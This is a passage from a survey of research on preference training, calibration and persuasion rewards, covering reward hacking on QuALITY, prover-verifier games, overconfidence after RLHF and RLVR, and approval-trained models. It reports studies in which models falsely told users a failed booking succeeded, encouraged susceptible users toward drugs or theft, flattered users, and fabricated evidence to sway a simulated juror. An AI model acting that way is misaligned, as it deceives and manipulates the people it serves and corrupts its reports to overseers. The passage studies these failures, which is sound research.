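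The corrected run also differed from the original in several ways. The researchers replaced Llama 2, whose context window is too short for most of the full stories, with Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the order of the reasoning and the answer. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to ask whether the answer was correct and to describe a checker that labels quotations as verified or unverified. If the checker worked as described, invented quotations, which were a major source of the original effect, would have earned much less reward.

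To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers restored the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the gain. But reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define in this test as accuracy falling while the reward rises, no longer occurred. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the hacking entirely to the missing information, because the newer model or the new prompts removed the decline even when the information was still missing.

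This definition also leaves out much of what Wen and colleagues were measuring. They claimed only that approval rose much more than accuracy, not that accuracy had to fall. A model whose accuracy stays near 50 per cent while its arguments become more persuasive would fit that claim. The run with restored truncation could be such a case, but testing this would require human judges.

Chandna and colleagues did not use human judges. They also corrected only one of the three settings, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors and they had a small academic budget. The corrected run shows that the same general kind of reward can improve accuracy when the relevant text is available, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors became easier or harder for people to detect.

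### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers stand by their claim. They say the reward models were flawed by design, because the study was meant to simulate imperfect supervision. They also point out that they never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intended. If it did, behaviour that results from exploiting ordinary human preferences would count as intended too.

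They defend withholding the story from judges as realistic because people with little time can't check every claim against a long article. Earlier experiments on QuALITY had also used judges who could not read the passage. They also say that popular reinforcement-learning software routinely truncates text and that smaller companies may not be able to afford training on long texts.

The argument about intent is reasonable. The models learned from a reward that did not involve the human judges and was not directly designed to mislead them. Their answers still misled the judges, even though the judges had the passage and were paid to be right.

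The argument that the setup was realistic is weaker. A hurried reader can still search a passage for a quotation, but these reward models had nothing to search. The judges in one of the earlier experiments also had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens, so the researchers could have given the reward models far more of each story without switching to a different model.

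The paper said that it examined behaviour arising from "standard, innocuous practices", but the reply describes the study as a model organism, which in this field means a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem they want to study. Such a study can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training.

### Another experiment with human judges

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the human part of the study, with either the original or the corrected training. The closest comparison is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which an OpenAI team trained GPT-4-family models on grade-school mathematics and had people judge the solutions in limited time.

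In their method, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller model (the verifier) estimates whether each is correct. The prover plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it gets the highest reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Training alternates between the two models, so the verifier keeps learning from the latest incorrect solutions written to fool it.

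Over successive rounds, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's. GPT-4 also rated individual steps of the sneaky solutions as correct more often, which suggests that the flaws had become subtler. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions hard for a small model to check were also hard for people to check.

Wen and colleagues' argument depends partly on the claim that training against an automatic stand-in for human judges produces errors that also fool people. OpenAI's experiment supports this claim with different models and a different subject. But OpenAI rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong and convincing, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary preference training would have the same result.

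Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to reach the right answer. It became highly accurate, but its solutions looked unlike human-written ones and were hard for people to judge. Rewarding correctness can therefore also make people worse judges, by making the working harder to follow rather than more persuasive. Wen and colleagues found something similar on the reading questions, where correctness training left explanations unconvincing. In programming, however, judges became better calibrated.

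The helpful prover was easier to judge but less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to reduce it by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, turn the solution into an argument that a verifier can check.

### How far the result applies to ordinary RLHF

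Some of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims about what a model does from claims about what causes that behaviour, and argue that each needs its own kind of support. Their paper, *Position*, is about standards of evidence in research on deception and similar behaviour in AI. Fluri, who worked on the re-examination, also helped supervise this paper.

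The behavioural claim is well supported for the models that Wen and colleagues tested. Judges approved many more of the models' wrong answers after training in all three settings, and the re-examination didn't dispute that measurement. But the evidence comes from three small models, two of them built on Llama 2, which was released in 2023. The researchers also didn't test judges with more expertise or more time.

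The causal claim is weaker, especially for the reading questions. There the experiment shows what happens when the reward model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and the model being trained usually lacks the facts too. In RLHF, developers normally give the reward model the whole prompt, including any document the question is about. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that this study shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

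The conditions of the reading experiment can still arise in practice. Even with the full text, a reward model may be unable to follow a difficult proof or may lack the specialist knowledge to notice a false medical claim. Raters with a few minutes per answer face the same problem. The risk that training makes wrong answers more convincing is probably greatest when neither the raters nor the reward model can detect the errors and the policy can't easily learn to avoid them. On easier tasks, the policy may earn a high reward more easily by learning to answer correctly, as in the corrected run.

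Higher accuracy can still come with more convincing errors. In the earlier calculation with a reward for both correctness and polish, accuracy rose, but the remaining wrong answers also became more polished. Something similar could have happened in the corrected run, where reported accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. If the false positive rate also rose from 41 to 65 per cent, as it did with the original task-specific reward, then of every 100 answers, judges would have approved about 21 wrong ones before training and about 18 afterwards. They would have accepted slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but would have been less likely to catch any particular one.

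## What happens to the confidence a model expresses?

A convincing wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. Readers who can't check an answer can use the model's stated confidence to decide whether to rely on it, if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

A model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence it states, as in "I am 90 per cent sure". Researchers calculate the probability from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model answers "Canberra" in nine of ten attempts, the probability is about 90 per cent. The model generates the stated figure as text, so it may not match the probability, and training can change one without changing the other.

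### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and compare each band's mean confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

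$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\big|$$

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, provide an extreme example. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it could settle with at least a 50 per cent chance, estimate its chance of settling each one, and then attempt them. The table covers the 87 that were clearly stated and still open.

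| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Share solved | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The weighted average gap is 51 points, a calibration error of 0.51. Because the model was overconfident in every band, the overall mean stated chance (62 per cent) minus the overall share solved (10 per cent) gives almost the same result. The test was harsh because the model chose problems it gave itself a high chance of solving, and such a list tends to include many that it misjudged.

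The estimates still helped to separate solved problems from unsolved ones. A solved problem had a higher stated chance of success than an unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This ranking score, known as AUROC, differs from calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50 per cent has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a reader choose which answers to trust.

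### Probabilities and stated confidence after RLHF

Preference training can distort a model's probabilities even when they start out accurate. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70 per cent of the time on each of a group of similar questions, and the favourite is right on 70 per cent of them. If a reward model scores the favourite one point higher than the alternative, ideal training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises its probability to about 95 per cent, although it is still right on only 70 per cent of the questions.

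OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows that before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After post-training, the match was much worse.

Stated confidence held up better in an early comparison. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five models that had gone through RLHF. They estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, then asked the model to state its confidence. In another version, the model had to offer four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the likeliest. These are GPT-4's calibration errors:

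| Test | Sampled probability | Stated confidence | Stated, with four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampled probability in finished models. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, though not for Claude 1 on SciQ and TruthfulQA. This doesn't show that RLHF improved stated confidence, which may have looked good partly because RLHF had damaged the probabilities. They also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities.

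### Do reward models favour stated confidence?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added a confidence score to each on a scale of 0 to 10, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer the low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores. This bias may come partly from human raters' trust in assertive answers.

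Leng and colleagues also asked two models to rate their confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, before and after preference training. One model was trained with PPO and the other with DPO. Both gave a wide range of ratings before training and mostly high ones afterwards.

The researchers then tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that won their original comparison and low confidence on answers that lost. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged but removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the score:

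$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the answer alone, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a stated confidence of 90 per cent adds 0.8 points and one of 10 per cent subtracts 0.8. The effects are reversed for an answer one point below average. The table gives calibration errors for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written working.

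| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |

Both corrections lowered the error on all four tests, and accuracy stayed within about two points of ordinary PPO's. But they did not reliably improve how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On SciQ, the ranking score fell from 0.65 with ordinary PPO to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C, so much of the drop in error probably came from lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Both methods also use the reward model's preferences or existing labels in place of correctness, so they can still encourage confidence in a wrong answer that raters like.

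Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B it lowered the calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. The model had become more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't fall. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, mean confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from about 93 to 94 per cent, while accuracy rose from 71.8 to 76.4 per cent. The model was already very overconfident before RLHF. On GSM8K without working, it got 12 per cent of the problems right and was about 98 per cent confident.

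### Measurements on newer models

Some recent models are fairly well calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent scores 0.1875 on average.

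Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so calibration alone doesn't explain the differences between models.

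Other tests show a similar spread. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both got 97.1 per cent right, but Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 89.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 97.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 97.8 per cent confident but got only 84.3 per cent right. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests models on a harder task, filling gaps in proofs. It reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41 per cent of the time.

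These models went through many stages of training, so the results can't show which stage made a model better or worse calibrated. They do show that a model can go through modern post-training without becoming severely overconfident.

### Why a correctness reward encourages guessing

An automatic check can also encourage overconfidence, even though it doesn't reward confident wording. With RLVR's 0/1 reward, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. Under GRPO, if a model answers "I don't know" 15 times and guesses correctly once, the correct guess has an advantage of 3.87 and each "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.26. Training then makes "I don't know" less likely.

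If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - (1-p)c$ on average. Abstaining is therefore better when $p$ is below $c/(1+c)$. With a one-point penalty, guessing would be worthwhile only when $p$ is above 50 per cent.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how reinforcement learning affects refusals. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know. They then gave the models problems that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of the unanswerable problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Refusal rates fell for the other models too.

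The researchers then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing to answer them. They evaluated the models on the same test of unanswerable problems and on GSM8K, whose problems all have answers.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary RLVR | Refusals, with 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary → with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% |
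| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% |

The change also carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94 per cent of questions such as where all aliens are located when trained with the new mixture, and 1 per cent without it.

The loss of accuracy may come partly from how the reward works. If a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, refusing earns a reward 10 per cent of the time, and attempting an answer earns one $0.9p$ of the time, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving an answerable problem. Refusing therefore earns more on problems the model would solve less than about 11 per cent of the time. The training data may also have lowered accuracy, because o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and human reviewers judged only 87 per cent of a sample to be correct.

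### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the usual reward, a method they call RLCR:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, and among answers with $q = p$, it is highest for the one most likely to be right. The table compares the average rewards when $p$ is 0.3, treating an abstention as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

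| Response | 0/1 reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Guess, 30% confident | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Guess, 60% confident | 0.30 | 0 |
| Guess, 95% confident | 0.30 | −0.33 |

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed to answer. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

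| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR appeared to improve calibration on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. Adding accuracy and calibration error again suggests that mean confidence rose from about 93 per cent to nearly 100. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed, so the higher confidence made calibration worse. The ranking score on HotpotQA was 0.69 after RLCR but 0.50 after RLVR, which means that the RLVR model's stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

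The reward for guessing doesn't fully explain this rise, because the RLVR model stated its confidence only during testing, and no reward had ever depended on that number. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered the error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar rise when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 went from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, measured only in the confidence bands where it was overconfident, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

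The DCPO paper disagrees with Damani and colleagues about whether improving calibration lowers accuracy. In its experiments, their method, RLCR, reduced overconfidence but scored lower than GRPO in mathematics. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The paper reports that DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model.

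A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open reasoning models stated less than 50 per cent confidence in fewer than 5 per cent of their answers. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error but did not improve its ranking score. After training, the model solved 39.1 per cent fewer problems on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that stated confidence clusters on a few values after RLCR or DCPO, whether the answers are right or wrong.

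Wang and colleagues attribute this to how reinforcement learning works. If a model nearly always states 95 per cent confidence, training has few chances to reinforce a lower figure such as 30 per cent. Damani and colleagues may have had more success because they started from a base model and used questions with visibly missing evidence.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on answers with a wide range of confidence levels, to give it more variety to learn from. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness, counted as 100 per cent if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its correct answers get a target of 70 per cent and its wrong ones 20 per cent. The researchers report that this improved both calibration and ranking with five reinforcement-learning methods,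 while accuracy stayed similar.

### Is overconfidence peculiar to human preferences?

Training on human comparisons is not the only cause of overconfidence. The Qwen model that Damani and colleagues started from was already about 93 per cent confident on HotpotQA while getting 40 per cent right, and RLVR made it more confident without any human comparisons. The DPO study in which a model rejected fewer of its own errors after training also took its labels from an answer key.

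Human preferences can add a separate incentive to express confidence, because a reward model may score the same answer higher when it states more confidence. Raters could counteract the incentive to guess by preferring an honest "I don't know", but most participants in Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' experiment chose a falsehood. None of these studies trained the same model with each kind of reward and compared its stated confidence, so it remains unclear which kind increases overconfidence more.

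## What happens when approval or changed belief is the whole reward?

Ordinary RLHF rewards correctness to the extent that raters notice it. Some developers and researchers have trained models on signals that don't measure correctness, such as a user's thumbs-up or a change in a listener's opinion. Correctness then increases the reward only if it pleases the user or persuades the listener. These extreme cases show how human feedback can change a model's behavior when little else in the reward counteracts it.

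### Annotators, users and listeners

| Who gives the feedback | What it records | When a false claim lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Which answer is better under written guidelines | When the annotator notices it |
| User | Whether the user liked the answer enough to react | When the user notices it and minds |
| Listener | How far the listener's opinion moved towards a chosen view | When it makes the argument less convincing |

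Developers tell annotators to judge quality and can require them to look facts up. Users get no such instructions and rarely react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1 per cent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer. When changed belief is the reward, researchers ask for a listener's opinion before and after the answer and reward the model for the difference, without asking the listener to judge the answer itself.

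Users also reveal more about themselves than annotators do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages may show that this person is easy to please or mislead. An annotator who chats with the model before rating it reveals similar information.

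### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers. After each round, they collected new conversations and trained again.

In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the model steered users away from booking instead.

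This result carries over to ordinary RLHF quite well. An annotator who sees only the conversation can't tell that the booking failed either. Similarly, the reward model in the QuALITY experiment couldn't check quotations against the story because it never received the text. Showing annotators the tool's output would remove this particular opportunity to mislead them.

In another setting, users told the model about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, yet it learned to encourage those users and to give the others sensible advice. This result generalizes less well, because it depends on the model having clues about who will rate the answer.

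Williams and colleagues trained the model without written reasoning. When they asked for it afterwards, the model almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The examples they studied suggest that rewarding a conclusion can teach a model to argue for it, but the researchers did not measure how often each kind of distortion occurred.

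The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real users give such feedback. It does show that the resulting behaviour would be easy to miss, because the trained models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed.

### Real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

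OpenAI's tests before release, which cover mathematics and coding as well as chat, had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

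The episode shows that a model can please users while getting worse by its developer's own standards. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI doesn't say what the main reward signal was, so we can't conclude that paid annotators' judgments would have prevented the problem.

Han and colleagues measured the effect of user approval more precisely. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. For two of the versions, they added a third reward model that predicted Love reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

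| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Because Love reactions are rare, a 28 per cent rise means only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The models' tone became more cheerful, while the length of their answers barely changed. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction, since people often react as a conversation ends. The model trained with the highest weight on Love reactions sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

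The gain in approval came mostly from a change in presentation. Han and colleagues found that their Love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and considered it useful only for tone and style. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so the drop in that score does not prove that the answers became less accurate.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chat model already in public use, reports related problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave no rating when the model asked a clarifying question, then rated the concrete answer that followed. A reward model trained on these ratings scored wordy answers above clarifying questions, even though asking may be the best response to an ambiguous problem. The developers used scores from such reward models only to help rank sampled answers and did not train the chat model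 directly against them.

Biases caused by users choosing when to react should be weaker in ordinary RLHF, because annotators compare whatever answers they receive. A preference for a pleasant tone could affect both user reactions and annotator comparisons.

### Buyers, voters and readers

Approval can also take the form of a choice. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two texts. The models then learned to imitate the text that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

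GPT-4o checked the models' outputs for problems such as false product claims, disinformation and populist rhetoric. The rates of these problems rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose most, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent with the variant that used comments. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they first appear. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of pitches, a relative increase of 57 per cent. If there was one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be an increase from about 9 pitches to 15. The trained model's pitches beat the original model's only 50.08 per cent of the time, so the extra misrepresentation did not noticeably help sales.

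The simulated audience predicted people's choices to some extent. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama model and one by the trained model, and people chose the trained model's 520 times out of 925 (56 per cent). But a buyer's choice depends on how attractive the product sounds, while an annotator comparing two answers to a factual question has more reason to care whether they are true.

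### Changing people's political opinions

The largest study of belief change is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model was instructed to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured each model's effect as the difference between its participants' final opinions and those of a control group.

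The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, this reward model picked the best of at least 12 replies, and the persuading model did not change. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

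A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The table shows how persuasion and the share of accurate claims changed. The last row compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in points |
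|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, reward model chooses replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama 3.1, imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Imitation made models more accurate, but its gain in persuasion was not statistically significant. When models did become more persuasive, they became less accurate. Imitation may have raised accuracy because some of the conversations came from stronger models, such as GPT-4o.

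Models were most persuasive when they gave many facts, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

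Falling accuracy therefore looks more like a side effect of making many claims that listeners can't check during a short conversation. In the most persuasive conditions, models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent overall. By these figures, a listener in the most persuasive conditions heard about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 overall.

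Annotators in ordinary RLHF could create similar pressure if they reward detail without checking it, as the voters in *Search Arena* apparently did with citations. But they don't usually ask a model to defend an assigned position, and they compare answers instead of reporting whether an answer changed their minds. The two versions of GPT-4o come closest to ordinary post-training, since OpenAI trained neither for this study. But OpenAI may have changed many things between them, so preference training may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

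A smaller experiment found no clear benefit from preference optimisation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) divided 835 people in the United States into five groups, each of which read short texts on ten political issues. The researchers started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally used a variant of DPO to train it towards arguments that had changed readers' minds more.

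Imitation increased the average change in attitude by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added only 0.03. With about 175 people in each of the two groups compared, the true effect of preference optimisation could plausibly be between about −0.18 and +0.24. The preference pairs also came from data the model had already learned to imitate. The researchers chose the training settings by having a language model judge the texts' coherence, not their persuasiveness.

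Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the reward model helped and imitation did not. The studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. Together they suggest that training on preferences for persuasive text doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. But Dalmiere and colleagues' results are weak evidence about RLHF in general, because they started from a very unusual model and ran the final stage on reused data.

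### Reinforcement learning on a juror's belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, went further and used belief change to train the persuading model itself. Their material came from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The policy played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case, and another language model played the juror. After each of three arguments, the juror gave a probability of conviction. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

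$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability and $\mu_3$ the final one. A "stubborn" juror started at 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. After 100 steps of training with GRPO, Qwen3-4B's average shift with this juror had risen from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The researchers could count fabrications more reliably than in an open-ended argument because the prosecutor was supposed to use only the listed evidence. The policy also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror to change its belief. Without further training, it also fabricated more in two other tasks, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

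Sound arguments also earned reward. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations, controlling for differences between cases, prompts and models, and found that larger shifts in the juror's belief were associated with logical appeals as well as with fabrication, misrepresentation and coercive language. These are correlations, so they don't show how much each tactic moved the juror. But the reward clearly did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, and training could reinforce whichever was easier to find.

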